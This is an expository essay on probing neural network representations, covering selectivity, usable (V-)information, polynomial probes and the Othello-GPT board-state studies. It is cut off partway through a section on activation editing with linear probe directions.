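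Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data. With infinitely many examples, a probe could learn to identify the word from its BERT vector, but 38,000 Turkish examples were apparently too few for it to do this well enough. So even the most powerful probes they could train were partly measuring how easy the information was to extract. No actual probe reaches the ideal that the theorem describes. This weakens the case for using the best available probe, because the result depends on the probe and the amount of data as well as on the activations.

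### Selectivity as a limit on the probe

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed restricting probes by choosing those that score high on both accuracy and selectivity. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which is their test with random word labels. For part-of-speech tagging, these criteria favour the linear probe, whose selectivity was 26.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the MLP.

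Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, dependency edges, in which the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In "the dog barked", for example, "dog" depends on "barked". For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules for which word the probe should choose: the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning its score for a pair of words has the same form as an attention score.

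| Probe | Dependency edges (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default settings | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Bilinear, tuned for selectivity | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, tuned | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, tuned | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

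The bilinear probe was the most selective in both groups, and an MLP was the most accurate. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot access some information about syntax trees, so researchers may sometimes want an MLP. But tuning cut the gap between the bilinear probe and the best MLP from 4.9 points to 1.8, so much of the original difference came from the settings.

Hewitt and Liang also looked at the probes' mistakes on parts of speech. MLP probes often labelled singular proper names ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in the name of a company, as plural. Linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a proper name, although the network had not. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that relying on the linear probe would mislead researchers more often, because the MLP made fewer mistakes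 overall. They are right if the aim is to estimate information, but a lower error rate does not show whether the probe or the network combined the two signs.

Pimentel and colleagues object to the control tasks as well. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, because a person who knows a language has also memorised a great deal about individual words. They also point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which looks nothing like a linguistic ability.

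When only a nonlinear probe succeeds, selectivity has a more serious weakness, which is that it limits how much a probe can memorise but not what it can combine. Hewitt and Liang obtained a fairly selective MLP by cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. It was still 97.2% accurate on parts of speech, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. But two hidden units are enough to compute an XOR, so a probe could be too small to memorise a vocabulary and still compute a property that the network never computed.

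### Information available to a particular reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information in a way that makes the choice of probe explicit. It begins with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the sender's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Mutual information doesn't distinguish the two readers because its definition allows any computation.

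Their replacement, V-information, depends on a set V of permitted predictors, which they call a predictive family. Each predictor *q* in V assigns probabilities to the labels. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve, or, strictly, the value it can approach as closely as one likes:

*H*_V(*T* | *R*) = minimum over *q* in V of the average of −log *q*(*t* | *r*)

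The V-information is the reduction in loss that comes from seeing the vector:

*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*_V(*T*) is the lowest loss without the vector. Xu and colleagues require the family to include predictors that ignore their input, so that adding the vector can't raise the lowest loss.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict a number with a fixed amount of noise, V-information is the total variance multiplied by *R*², the share of variance that linear regression explains. If V contains linear maps followed by a softmax, V-information is the quantity that a linear probe estimates. So a researcher who chooses a linear probe is choosing V. The probe may badly underestimate the mutual information and still accurately estimate the information that a linear function can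 extract.

XOR shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is the XOR of *x*₁ and *x*₂. The label then has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Activation vector | Mutual information | V-information, linear family | V-information, MLP family |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*x*₁, *x*₂) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (*x*₁, *x*₂, XOR) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

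The result is zero even though a line can get three of the four corners right, because the loss also depends on how confident the probe is. Any line that gets three corners right adds more loss at the fourth than it removes at the other three. The average loss is lowest when the probe ignores the vector and gives both answers a probability of ½ at every corner.

Between the two rows, the network has computed the XOR. This adds nothing to the mutual information, but it raises the linear V-information from 0 to 1 bit. V-information therefore doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it accounts for what happens when someone decrypts a message, and for the way linear probes improve from layer to layer in an image classifier.

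Restricting the family also makes estimation more reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that for a linear family, when the numbers involved are bounded, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of examples. Estimates of mutual information in high dimensions have no comparably practical guarantee, which helps explain the impossible results for Turkish.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the definition to networks and notes that a highly nonlinear code can have high mutual information but low usable information. One example is a representation that only a nonlinear probe can decode, which has little V-information for linear probes and much more for MLPs. Supporters of linear and of richer probes can agree on both measurements, but they still disagree about which family matters. The definition doesn't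 resolve this, because V must be chosen before applying it.

### Copying the component that reads

One way to choose the family is to base it on the network's architecture. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same form as the component whose access to information the researcher wants to measure. V is then the set of functions that this component could compute with different weights. This principle supports linear probes at the last layer of a classifier, but other components may require richer probes.

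Their example is an attention head, the only kind of component in a transformer that combines information from several words. The attentional probe has its own key and query matrices, *K* and *Q*, the same size as the network's, and researchers train them to recover the sentence's syntax tree. For word *i* and a candidate word *j*, with activation vectors *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the score is the usual dot product (*K r*ᵢ) · (*Q r*ⱼ), and a softmax over all candidates for word *i* turns the scores into weights. The probability of a whole tree is the product of its edges' weights, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. The loss is low when the correct tree has a high probability.

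A purely linear score would fail at this task. If the score were *u*·*r*ᵢ + *v*·*r*ⱼ, the first term would be the same for every candidate *j* and would cancel in the softmax. Every word in the sentence would then have the same preferences among the candidates, even if each vector clearly represented its own word's role. "The" and "dog" would have to favour the same word, whether "barked" or "dog". Finding a relation between two words requires multiplying something from one vector by something from the other, as attention heads do.

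The researchers used a more powerful neural network to estimate that an English sentence contains on average 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer. It extracted at most 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models. The probe did much worse on an untrained network of the same shape. V-information therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which mutual information could not do.

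They also tested a more constrained version, modelled on an earlier "structural probe" for syntax, in which *K* and *Q* are the same matrix. The score of *i* for *j* then equals the score of *j* for *i*, although grammatical dependence runs in only one direction. This version recovered 23 bits. An attention head in BERT has separate key and query matrices, so the network could access the 5 bits that this probe missed. A probe that is simpler than the component it stands for will underestimate what that component could extract, just as an overly powerful probe will overestimate it.

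An attention head could use the 28.0 bits if it had the right weights. To test the weights that BERT's heads actually have, Pimentel and colleagues put them into the tree formula and counted how often the result gave a word the correct parent. No head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree. The researchers leave open the possibility that several heads each handle some of the grammatical relations. They describe the probe's result as an upper limit on the information that the component uses, and say they don't know how far below it actual use falls.

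For an MLP layer, the principle supports MLP probes. If a probe with the same form and width as the layer succeeds where a linear probe fails, the layer could use the property. This doesn't show that the layer does use it, because the probe's weights are trained on the researcher's labels, while the layer's weights come from training the network.

The principle also doesn't determine which component to copy. One could argue that the probe should have the form of all the remaining layers, since they all use the activation vector. Such a probe could extract almost anything, so the theorem about BERT and the sentence would again apply. Pimentel and colleagues warn that with a family this large, the measurement would depend mostly on how well training went. If the probe copies a single attention head or MLP layer, the limits of the family matter more.

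### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor derive a family of probes without choosing a reader. Suppose that two models give identical outputs on every input. Their activations can still differ. One model might store every number at the last layer twice as large and have output weights half the size, and its scores would be the same. Lee and Kondor prove that at the last layer the activation vectors *h* and *h*′ of two such models can differ only by an affine map:

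*h*′ = *Ah* + *b*

where *A* is an invertible matrix and *b* is a constant vector. The proof assumes that the activation vectors span the whole space and that the output weights don't ignore any direction in it. Each model's scores then determine its activation vector through a linear map. Since the two models have the same scores, one vector is a linear function of the other, and constants in the output layer add the shift *b*.

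Lee and Kondor conclude that a good family of probes should be stable under affine maps. For every probe on *h*, the family should contain a probe that gives the same scores on *h*′ = *Ah* + *b*. Otherwise researchers might find a property in one model and miss it in the other only because the models use different coordinates. Linear probes meet this condition, since a weighted sum of the entries of *Ah* + *b* is also a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus a constant. A family whose probes may use only a few products of coordinates fails it. For example, if the first coordinate *x*₁ becomes *x*₁ + *x*₂, the single product *x*₁² becomes *x*₁² + 2*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂², which needs three products.

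Lee and Kondor's other requirement is that the probe be shallow, meaning that its family consists of all weighted sums of functions from some fixed, finite list. They prove that, for continuous functions with a single output, the only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree and the trivial family whose only member is zero. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of two coordinates.

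The reason is easiest to see with functions of one variable. A family that contains *x*² must also contain (*x* + 1)² = *x*² + 2*x* + 1, which is still a polynomial of degree 2. But a family that contains *eˣ* must also contain *e*²ˣ, *e*³ˣ and so on, and none of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list of functions can generate them all. ReLU fails similarly because shifting it moves the point where it bends, and there are infinitely many such points.

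MLP probes of a given width meet the theorem's symmetry requirement, because an MLP with bias terms can absorb any affine change to the activations in its first layer. They fail the other requirement, that the sum of two probes in the family also belong to the family, because adding two MLPs with 1,000 hidden units each generally requires one with 2,000. Someone who measures a probe's simplicity by its number of hidden units has little reason to accept that requirement.

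In practice, though, MLP probes were much less stable than linear probes. Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine maps to a set of 29 coordinates derived from the activations of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and retrained each kind of probe after every map. They report the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Linear probes averaged 0.969, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 across maps. MLPs with a similar number of weights averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Since the family of MLPs can express the same functions in every coordinate system, the variation must come from training.

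Full degree-2 probes have a practical problem too. For vectors of 512 numbers such a probe has 131,841 weights, and it took 44 minutes to train. For vectors of 768 numbers training exceeded the researchers' computing budget. They therefore prefer a restricted version with one product of two weighted sums:

(*v*₁·*x* + *b*₁)(*v*₂·*x* + *b*₂) + *w*·*x* + *b*

This resembles a single unit of a gated MLP. Like the MLPs, these probes are not closed under addition, but they are all polynomials of degree at most 2.

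### What the degree-2 gains show

Lee and Kondor tested the restricted probe on whether subjects and verbs agree in number, as in "the dogs bark" but not "the dogs barks". They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the activation vectors of a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores for each pair. They then trained another probe on these scores to predict whether the two words agreed. On Pythia-70m, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.733 and the degree-2 probe reached 0.901, a gain of 16.8 points. The gain was 19.0 points on Pythia-160m and 20.0 on Pythia-410m, where the degree-2 probe reached 0.955.

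The gain is large, but it is little evidence of how Pythia represents agreement. If singular is −1 and plural is 1, two words agree exactly when the product of their values is 1. The task therefore requires a product by construction, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge. More importantly, they took the subject and verb of every pair from different sentences, so that the probe couldn't use signs that two words came from the same sentence. The network had never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agreed, and the probe did all of the comparing. This is an unusually clear example of a nonlinear probe that succeeds by combining two linearly decodable properties, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

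Results for grammatical number itself support this reading. On Pythia-70m, a linear probe that classified words as singular or plural had a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, and a full degree-2 probe had 91.7%. Each word's grammatical number was represented almost linearly, and only the combination of the words' numbers was not.

An experiment by Lee and Kondor has a similar limitation. They gave two Pythia models sentences stating whether *A*, *B* and *C* were true, and looked for the lowest degree at which a probe could predict various combinations of the three. The XOR of *A* and *B* required degree 2 at every layer tested, and the XOR of all three required degree 3. They infer that the required degree depends on the task, not the layer. But the final probes received only the scores of linear probes for *A*, *B* and *C*. If some layer had stored the XOR in a direction of its own, the final probes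 would probably not have had access to it, and a linear probe on the full activation vector might have succeeded.

For detection in practice, it may not matter whether the model or the probe combines the features. Lee and Kondor also built a monitor for when a language model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is an XOR-type property of two scores, one for the risk of the request and one for refusal in the response. A linear probe on the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and the restricted degree-2 probe reached 0.976. An operator who wants to catch such responses has good reason to use the degree-2 probe, whether or not the model itself represents the mismatch.

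The theoretical argument is also weaker for most of the layers that researchers probe. Lee and Kondor prove that models with identical outputs must have activations that differ by an affine map, but only for the final readout. In the middle of a transformer, later weights can still compensate for affine changes, apart from the effects of normalisation, but equivalent models can also differ in other ways. Suppose two models both output the XOR of two facts. At the tenth layer, one has already stored the XOR as a separate number, while the other holds only the two facts and computes the XOR at the eleventh. No affine map turns the second model's activations into the first's. A linear probe for the XOR at the tenth layer would succeed on the first model and fail on the second, and both results would be correct, because only the first has computed the XOR by then. Lee and Kondor suggest that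 middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could justify richer families of probes than polynomials.

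## Othello: the board is found by nonlinear probes only

The best-known case in which an MLP probe succeeds and a linear probe fails is the Othello network of Li and colleagues. Their MLP probes recovered nearly the whole board from the network's activations, while linear probes got at least a fifth of the tiles wrong. To test whether the network uses this information to predict moves, Li and colleagues edited the activations, and the predictions changed as expected. For a while this looked like good evidence that a transformer can store and use information in a nonlinear form.

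### Why a tile's colour is not a weighted sum of the moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* allow only moves that trap at least one opposing disc. The new disc and another of the same colour must enclose an unbroken line of opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. The player then flips every trapped disc. A player with no such move misses a turn.

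A disc can change colour many times. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens on C4, then C4 and E4 enclose D4, which turns black. If White replies on C3, then C3 and E5 enclose D4 along a diagonal, and it turns white again. If White had replied on C5 instead, D4 would have stayed black.

A linear function of the move list gives each move a fixed weight, which may depend on the turn but not on the other moves. Li and colleagues note that such a function can compute whether a tile is empty, since a tile stays full once someone has played there (the four centre tiles are full from the start). It can't in general compute the colour, because it can't determine which moves flip a disc. If we knew that, we could add one each time Black flips D4 and subtract one each time White does. The flips alternate and D4 starts white, so the total would be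 1 when D4 is black and 0 when it is white. But a white move at C3 flips D4 only if D4 is black and the diagonal beyond it leads to a white disc, and those colours depend on earlier moves in the same way. A weighted sum can't count C3 in some games and ignore it in others.

### A network that only saw lists of moves

Li and colleagues used a network with 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. The network received no information about the board, the rules or the disc colours. Its embeddings started out random, so nothing in the input indicated that C3 is next to C4.

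The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves are random, the best strategy is to spread the probability over all the legal moves. After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. It had far less data, about 140,000 games including those held back for testing.

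There are too many possible games to memorise, but Li and colleagues still tested for memorisation. They trained another network on 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, although it had never seen a game start with that move.

### What the two kinds of probe recovered

The probes had to label each tile black, white or empty. Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, describes 64 independent MLP probes, one for each tile. The table gives the percentage of tiles that the probes got wrong after each layer.

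| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | MLP, untrained | MLP, championship games | MLP, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
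| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

On the network trained on random games, the best MLP probes misclassified roughly one tile per board, and the best linear probes roughly thirteen. The standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance variation does not plausibly explain the difference. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found the same pattern on the same network with the same three labels (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Their linear probes were at most 75.0% accurate, while their MLP probes reached 98.7%.

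The linear probes on the trained network were wrong on 20.4 to 23.1% of tiles, which is only slightly better than a probe that knew which tiles were full and guessed each disc's colour at random. About 47% of the tiles in the data held a disc, so that probe would be wrong on about 23.5% of all tiles. The linear probes therefore probably learned which tiles were full, which is a linear function of the moves anyway, and very little about colour.

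The MLP probes could not compute the board from the information that survives an untrained network's random weights, but this is a rather easy baseline to beat. They misclassified at least 25.4% of tiles there, more than the coin-tossing probe did. Apparently they could not even reliably determine from the activations which tiles were full, so a cleaner record of the moves might by itself have improved their score on the trained network.

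The trend across layers is better evidence that the network, rather than the probes, computed most of the board state. The probes' error fell at every layer up to the seventh, from 11.3% to 1.7%. Attention can collect all the earlier moves in the first layer, so probes that replayed the game from a clean list of moves should have done nearly as well after one or two layers as after seven. A probe with a single hidden layer also probably couldn't replay dozens of moves in which each flip depends on earlier ones.

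Neither comparison rules out a smaller contribution by the probe. The trained network may have computed simpler properties of the position, which an untrained network lacks, and stored each as a direction. The probe would then only need to combine them. If a tile's colour were the XOR of two such properties, each independent of the colour, only the MLP probe would find it. Li and colleagues found that the MLP probes became more accurate as they added hidden units, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a wider probe is better both at reading a complicated code and at combining simple properties.

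### Editing the board

Finding the board with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate this in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with the example of block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

Li's article in The Gradient uses a parable to explain the test of whether the network uses its representation of the board. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves, and eventually starts calling out legal moves of its own. On the windowsill the players find two kinds of birdseed, laid out like the current position. One of them rearranges the seeds, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the board in the network was harder than the parable suggests,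 because it took an MLP probe, while anyone can see the board in the seeds.

To rearrange the network's "seeds", Li and colleagues turned the training of a probe around. They kept the probe fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the activation vector *x*:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* · ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's prediction, *B*′ is the board with one disc flipped, *L* is the cross-entropy loss, and *α* sets the size of each step. After several steps the probe predicts the new colour.

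One such edit was unlikely to be enough, because Li and colleagues changed only the vector at the latest move, and the next layer could still retrieve the old position from the vectors at earlier moves. In one example, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer, and the probe's output at the sixth layer was the original colour again. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer from a chosen starting layer to the end, and in that example the later layers stopped undoing it. The choice of starting layer mattered because the network hasn't yet computed the board reliably in the early layers, and starting near the end leaves too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

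Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases where the edited board could have come from a legal game and 1,000 where it could not. The Gradient gives two disconnected blocks of discs as an example of an unreachable board. For an edited board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
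|---|---|---|
| Reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move on the list displaces a legal one and so counts twice. An average of 0.12 therefore means about one wrong move in every seventeen cases.

Testing unreachable boards helps rule out the possibility that the network stores only a code for the sequence of moves, which the probe translates into a board. No sequence of moves leads to an unreachable board, so such a code could not represent one, and there would be little reason to expect sensible predictions after the edit. But the network's predictions were just as good for unreachable boards as for reachable ones. Its later layers can evidently handle combinations of tiles that never occurred in training, which suggests that they use information about individual tiles.

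Li and colleagues also used the edits to find out which tiles matter for a given prediction. They flipped each disc in turn and mapped how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the important tiles were nearly always those that made the move legal: the discs it would trap and the disc at the far end of the line. The championship network's maps were more complicated, as one would expect if it had also learned some strategy. Both sets of maps are hard to explain if the edits merely disrupted the activations generally.

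### Could the probes have inferred the board from the legal moves?

*Large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum post from January 2023, raised the objection, which its author could not refute, that the probe might be working out the board from the legal moves. A network that predicts legal moves must contain information about which moves are legal, and a list of those moves usually reveals a good deal about the board. If the probe relies on that list, editing the activations until the probe outputs a new board would amount to editing the list, and it would be no surprise that the network then predicts the moves on the new list.

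Taken literally, this can't account for the probes' accuracy late in the game. With ten empty tiles left, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of legal moves, far too few to determine the colours of 54 discs. About a sixth of the positions in a full game have ten or fewer empty tiles, so frequent mistakes on them would have pushed the average error well above 1.7%. Also, information about legal moves should be easiest to extract after the eighth layer, from which the network computes its predictions, but the MLP probes' error rose there from 1.7% to 4.6%.

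A looser version of the objection is harder to dismiss. The network has to compute many intermediate facts about the position to find the legal moves, and the probe might compute the board from those facts.

### A nonlinear code or simpler features

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way". If they were right, the network computed and used each tile's colour, but this feature had no direction of its own. That would have been a clear counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in a transformer built much like a language model.

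The alternative was that the network stored simpler features as directions, and the MLP probe combined them to get the colours. The untrained baseline is compatible with this. So are the edits, though this is less obvious because they seem to show that the network uses exactly what the probe found.

A successful edit shows that the network uses something the probe depends on, but it doesn't show that the network uses the probe's output. In the XOR example, suppose the network stores two properties *x*₁ and *x*₂ and uses both to find legal moves, and a tile is black when they differ and white when they agree. Only the probe computes the colour. Its output is a function of *x*₁ and *x*₂ alone, so gradient descent can change that output only by changing one or both of them. Because the network uses these properties, its predictions change too, and they may change just as they would if the disc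 had been flipped.

The example also explains why editing with a linear probe would fail. To turn the tile white when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the edit must lower *x*₁ or raise *x*₂. When *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, it must do the opposite. An MLP probe's gradient can point in different directions at these two points. A linear probe's gradient is always a combination of the same three rows of weights, one for each label, and no single direction turns the tile white in both cases. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that edits with linear probes did worse than no edit at all. This result would be expected if the colour came from an XOR, but also if the network used some other nonlinear code for it.

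The edits put some limits on what the simpler features could be. If *x*₂ also helped determine the colours of other tiles, changing it would have disturbed predictions all over the board. Since there were so few errors, gradient descent must mostly have changed features specific to the tile being edited.

The linear probes failed at every layer, which in hindsight is the best reason the original results gave for doubting a nonlinear code. The failure suggests that no layer decoded the colours and wrote them into the residual stream. The linear probes' error even rose from the third layer to the eighth, while the network was presumably turning the board into a list of legal moves. So if the network used black and white as such, every component that needed a colour had to decode it from the nonlinear code again.

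Storing the board that way would make it awkward to work out legal moves. A move is legal if, for example, the next tile along some line holds an opposing disc and the one after it holds a disc of the player's own. A single ordinary neuron can check both facts if each has its own direction, but generally can't if each is an XOR of stored numbers. This doesn't prove that the simpler features existed, and in early 2023 nobody had yet said what they were.

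Neel Nanda reports hearing that Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg discussed the results and made opposite predictions. Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, predicted that the probe was computing the board from an underlying linear representation. Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the network had learned a nonlinear one. Wattenberg later joined Nanda and colleagues in showing that the board becomes linearly decodable if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear probe for the board reached 99.4% accuracy.

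## Othello: the same board becomes linear under different labels

Neel Nanda found the labels "mine" and "yours" by looking at single neurons in Li and colleagues' network. The network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both. Its later layers therefore need information about whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, but not about its color.

### A neuron that swapped colours on alternate moves

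Nanda noticed that some neurons in the MLP layers responded on every other move. One of them was neuron 1393 in layer 5 (the sixth layer, since Nanda counts layers and tiles from zero). When Black was to move, it responded if tile D1 was white and tile E2 was black. When White was to move, it responded if D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases D1 held one of the opponent's discs and E2 one of the player's own. The neuron also seemed to respond only when C0, the next tile on the same diagonal, was empty. In that position the player can legally move to C0 and trap the disc on D1.

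A single rule describes this neuron when the pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours", but labeling them "black" and "white" requires two rules that alternate every move.

Nanda then trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move. Both still used the labels black, white and empty, and both were almost perfectly accurate. Each also worked fairly well on the other player's positions when its "black" and "white" answers were swapped. The weights that separated black from white in one probe were nearly the negative of those in the other. A linear probe trained on all positions has to use the same weights for both players, so the two solutions cancel out.

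Nanda and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on all positions to classify each tile as mine, yours or empty, and accuracy rose through the layers from 90.9% to 99.6%. With the labels black, white and empty, the best linear probe had reached 75.0% and the best MLP probe 98.7%. To decide which tiles were "mine", they identified the player to move by whether the move number was odd or even, which gives the wrong player only after someone has missed a turn.

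The result does not depend on one training run. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a network of the same size from scratch and obtained almost the same accuracies with linear probes:

| Layer | Black, white or empty (%) | Mine, yours or empty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
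| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

A linear probe's error does not fall from layer to layer when the labels are absolute. If the same kind of probe is trained on relative labels, its error falls from about 9% to 0.5% across the layers, which reflects the network's progress in working out the board.

### Colour as a product

A little algebra shows why the change of labels matters so much. Let *p* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. For a given tile, let *m* be 1 if the disc on it is mine, −1 if it is yours, and 0 if the tile is empty. The tile's colour, with 1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, is then

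*c* = *m* · *p*

| Player to move | Tile | *p* | *m* | *c* | *m* + *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) | 2 |
| Black | yours | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) | 0 |
| Black | empty | 1 | 0 | 0 (empty) | 1 |
| White | mine | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) | 0 |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) | −2 |
| White | empty | −1 | 0 | 0 (empty) | −1 |

For tiles with a disc, this is an XOR: the disc is white when exactly one of *m* and *p* is −1.

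Suppose that *p* is equally often 1 and −1, that *m* averages zero, and that the two are independent. Then *c* averages zero as well, and its covariance with each of them is zero:

average of *c* · *m* = average of *m*² · *p* = (average of *m*²) × (average of *p*) = 0

average of *c* · *p* = average of *m* · *p*² = average of *m* = 0

The second line follows because *p*² is always 1. A linear regression of *c* on *m* and *p* would therefore give both a weight of zero, although together they determine *c* completely.

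An MLP probe needs only two hidden units:

*c* = ReLU(*m* + *p*) + ReLU(−*m* − *p*) − 1

The two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of *m* + *p*, which the last column of the table shows is 2 for black, 1 for empty and 0 for white. Subtracting 1 gives *c*. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' MLP probes had learned something like this. Both inputs should be easy to find, because the linear probes show that *m* has a direction, and *p* depends only on whether the move number is odd or even, which the network can get from its encoding of each move's position in the sequence.

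### Why the linear probes scored about 75%

If this account is right, a linear probe with absolute labels should identify the empty tiles but learn almost nothing about colour. We can use the rules of the game to calculate what that probe would score.

After *t* moves, 4 + *t* of the 64 tiles are full. A probe that recognises every empty tile and tosses a coin for the others gets half of the full tiles wrong, so its accuracy is

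1 − (4 + *t*)/128

That is 96% after the first move and 51% after the 59th, the last move the network reads. The average over all 59 moves is 73.4%.

Li and colleagues give two conflicting error rates for always answering "empty", 52.95% and 47%. The average number of full tiles over the 59 moves is 34, or 53.1% of the board, so the first figure must be the error rate, and the second is apparently the accuracy. The coin-tossing probe, which gets the colour of half the full tiles wrong, is therefore wrong on 26.6% of all tiles. Using the 47% figure would give 23.5%. The MLP probes on the untrained network were wrong on 25.4 to 26.4% of tiles, so one would then wrongly conclude that they could not distinguish full tiles from empty ones. They probably could, but they were barely better than chance at identifying colour.

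The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues and of Hazineh and colleagues scored one or two percentage points above 73.4%. A probe can gain that much by always guessing the colour of the player who has just moved, which requires only *p*. That player has added a disc and flipped at least one, so "yours" is slightly more common than "mine" on average, and *m* is not quite balanced. If a move flips two discs on average, it changes the difference between the players' totals by five, which leaves the player who has just moved about 2.5 discs ahead on average. The guess is then right on 1.25 more tiles than a coin toss would be, which adds 2 percentage points and brings the accuracy to 75.4%. Li and colleagues' linear probes, at 77 to 80%, must also use other information, such as the colour of discs in the corners, which can't be flipped.

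A linear probe that got three of the four combinations of *m* and *p* right for every occupied tile would be about 87% accurate. But training favours a probe that gives both answers equal probability, as in the earlier XOR example.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, retested the network and compared each probe with baselines that predict the board from simple facts about the moves. The most detailed baseline uses whether a tile has been played on, by which player, and how many moves ago, but doesn't account for flips. With absolute labels, this baseline was right on 80% of tiles and the linear probe on only 74.5%, so the probe's score gives no evidence that the network has computed even a single flip. With relative labels, the baseline was right on 81% and the linear probe on 98.6%, which is 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

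Garg also trained MLP probes on about 4,700 positions per tile, far fewer than Li and colleagues used. With absolute labels, these MLP probes reached only 89.2%. The linear probes with relative labels had the same amount of data. It seems an MLP probe can learn to multiply by *p* but needs many examples to do it well.

### Editing with a single direction

To check that the network uses the relative labels, Nanda and colleagues repeated the editing experiment on 1,000 test cases. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector for that tile to the residual stream at every layer:

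*x*′ = *x* + *α* · *w*_mine

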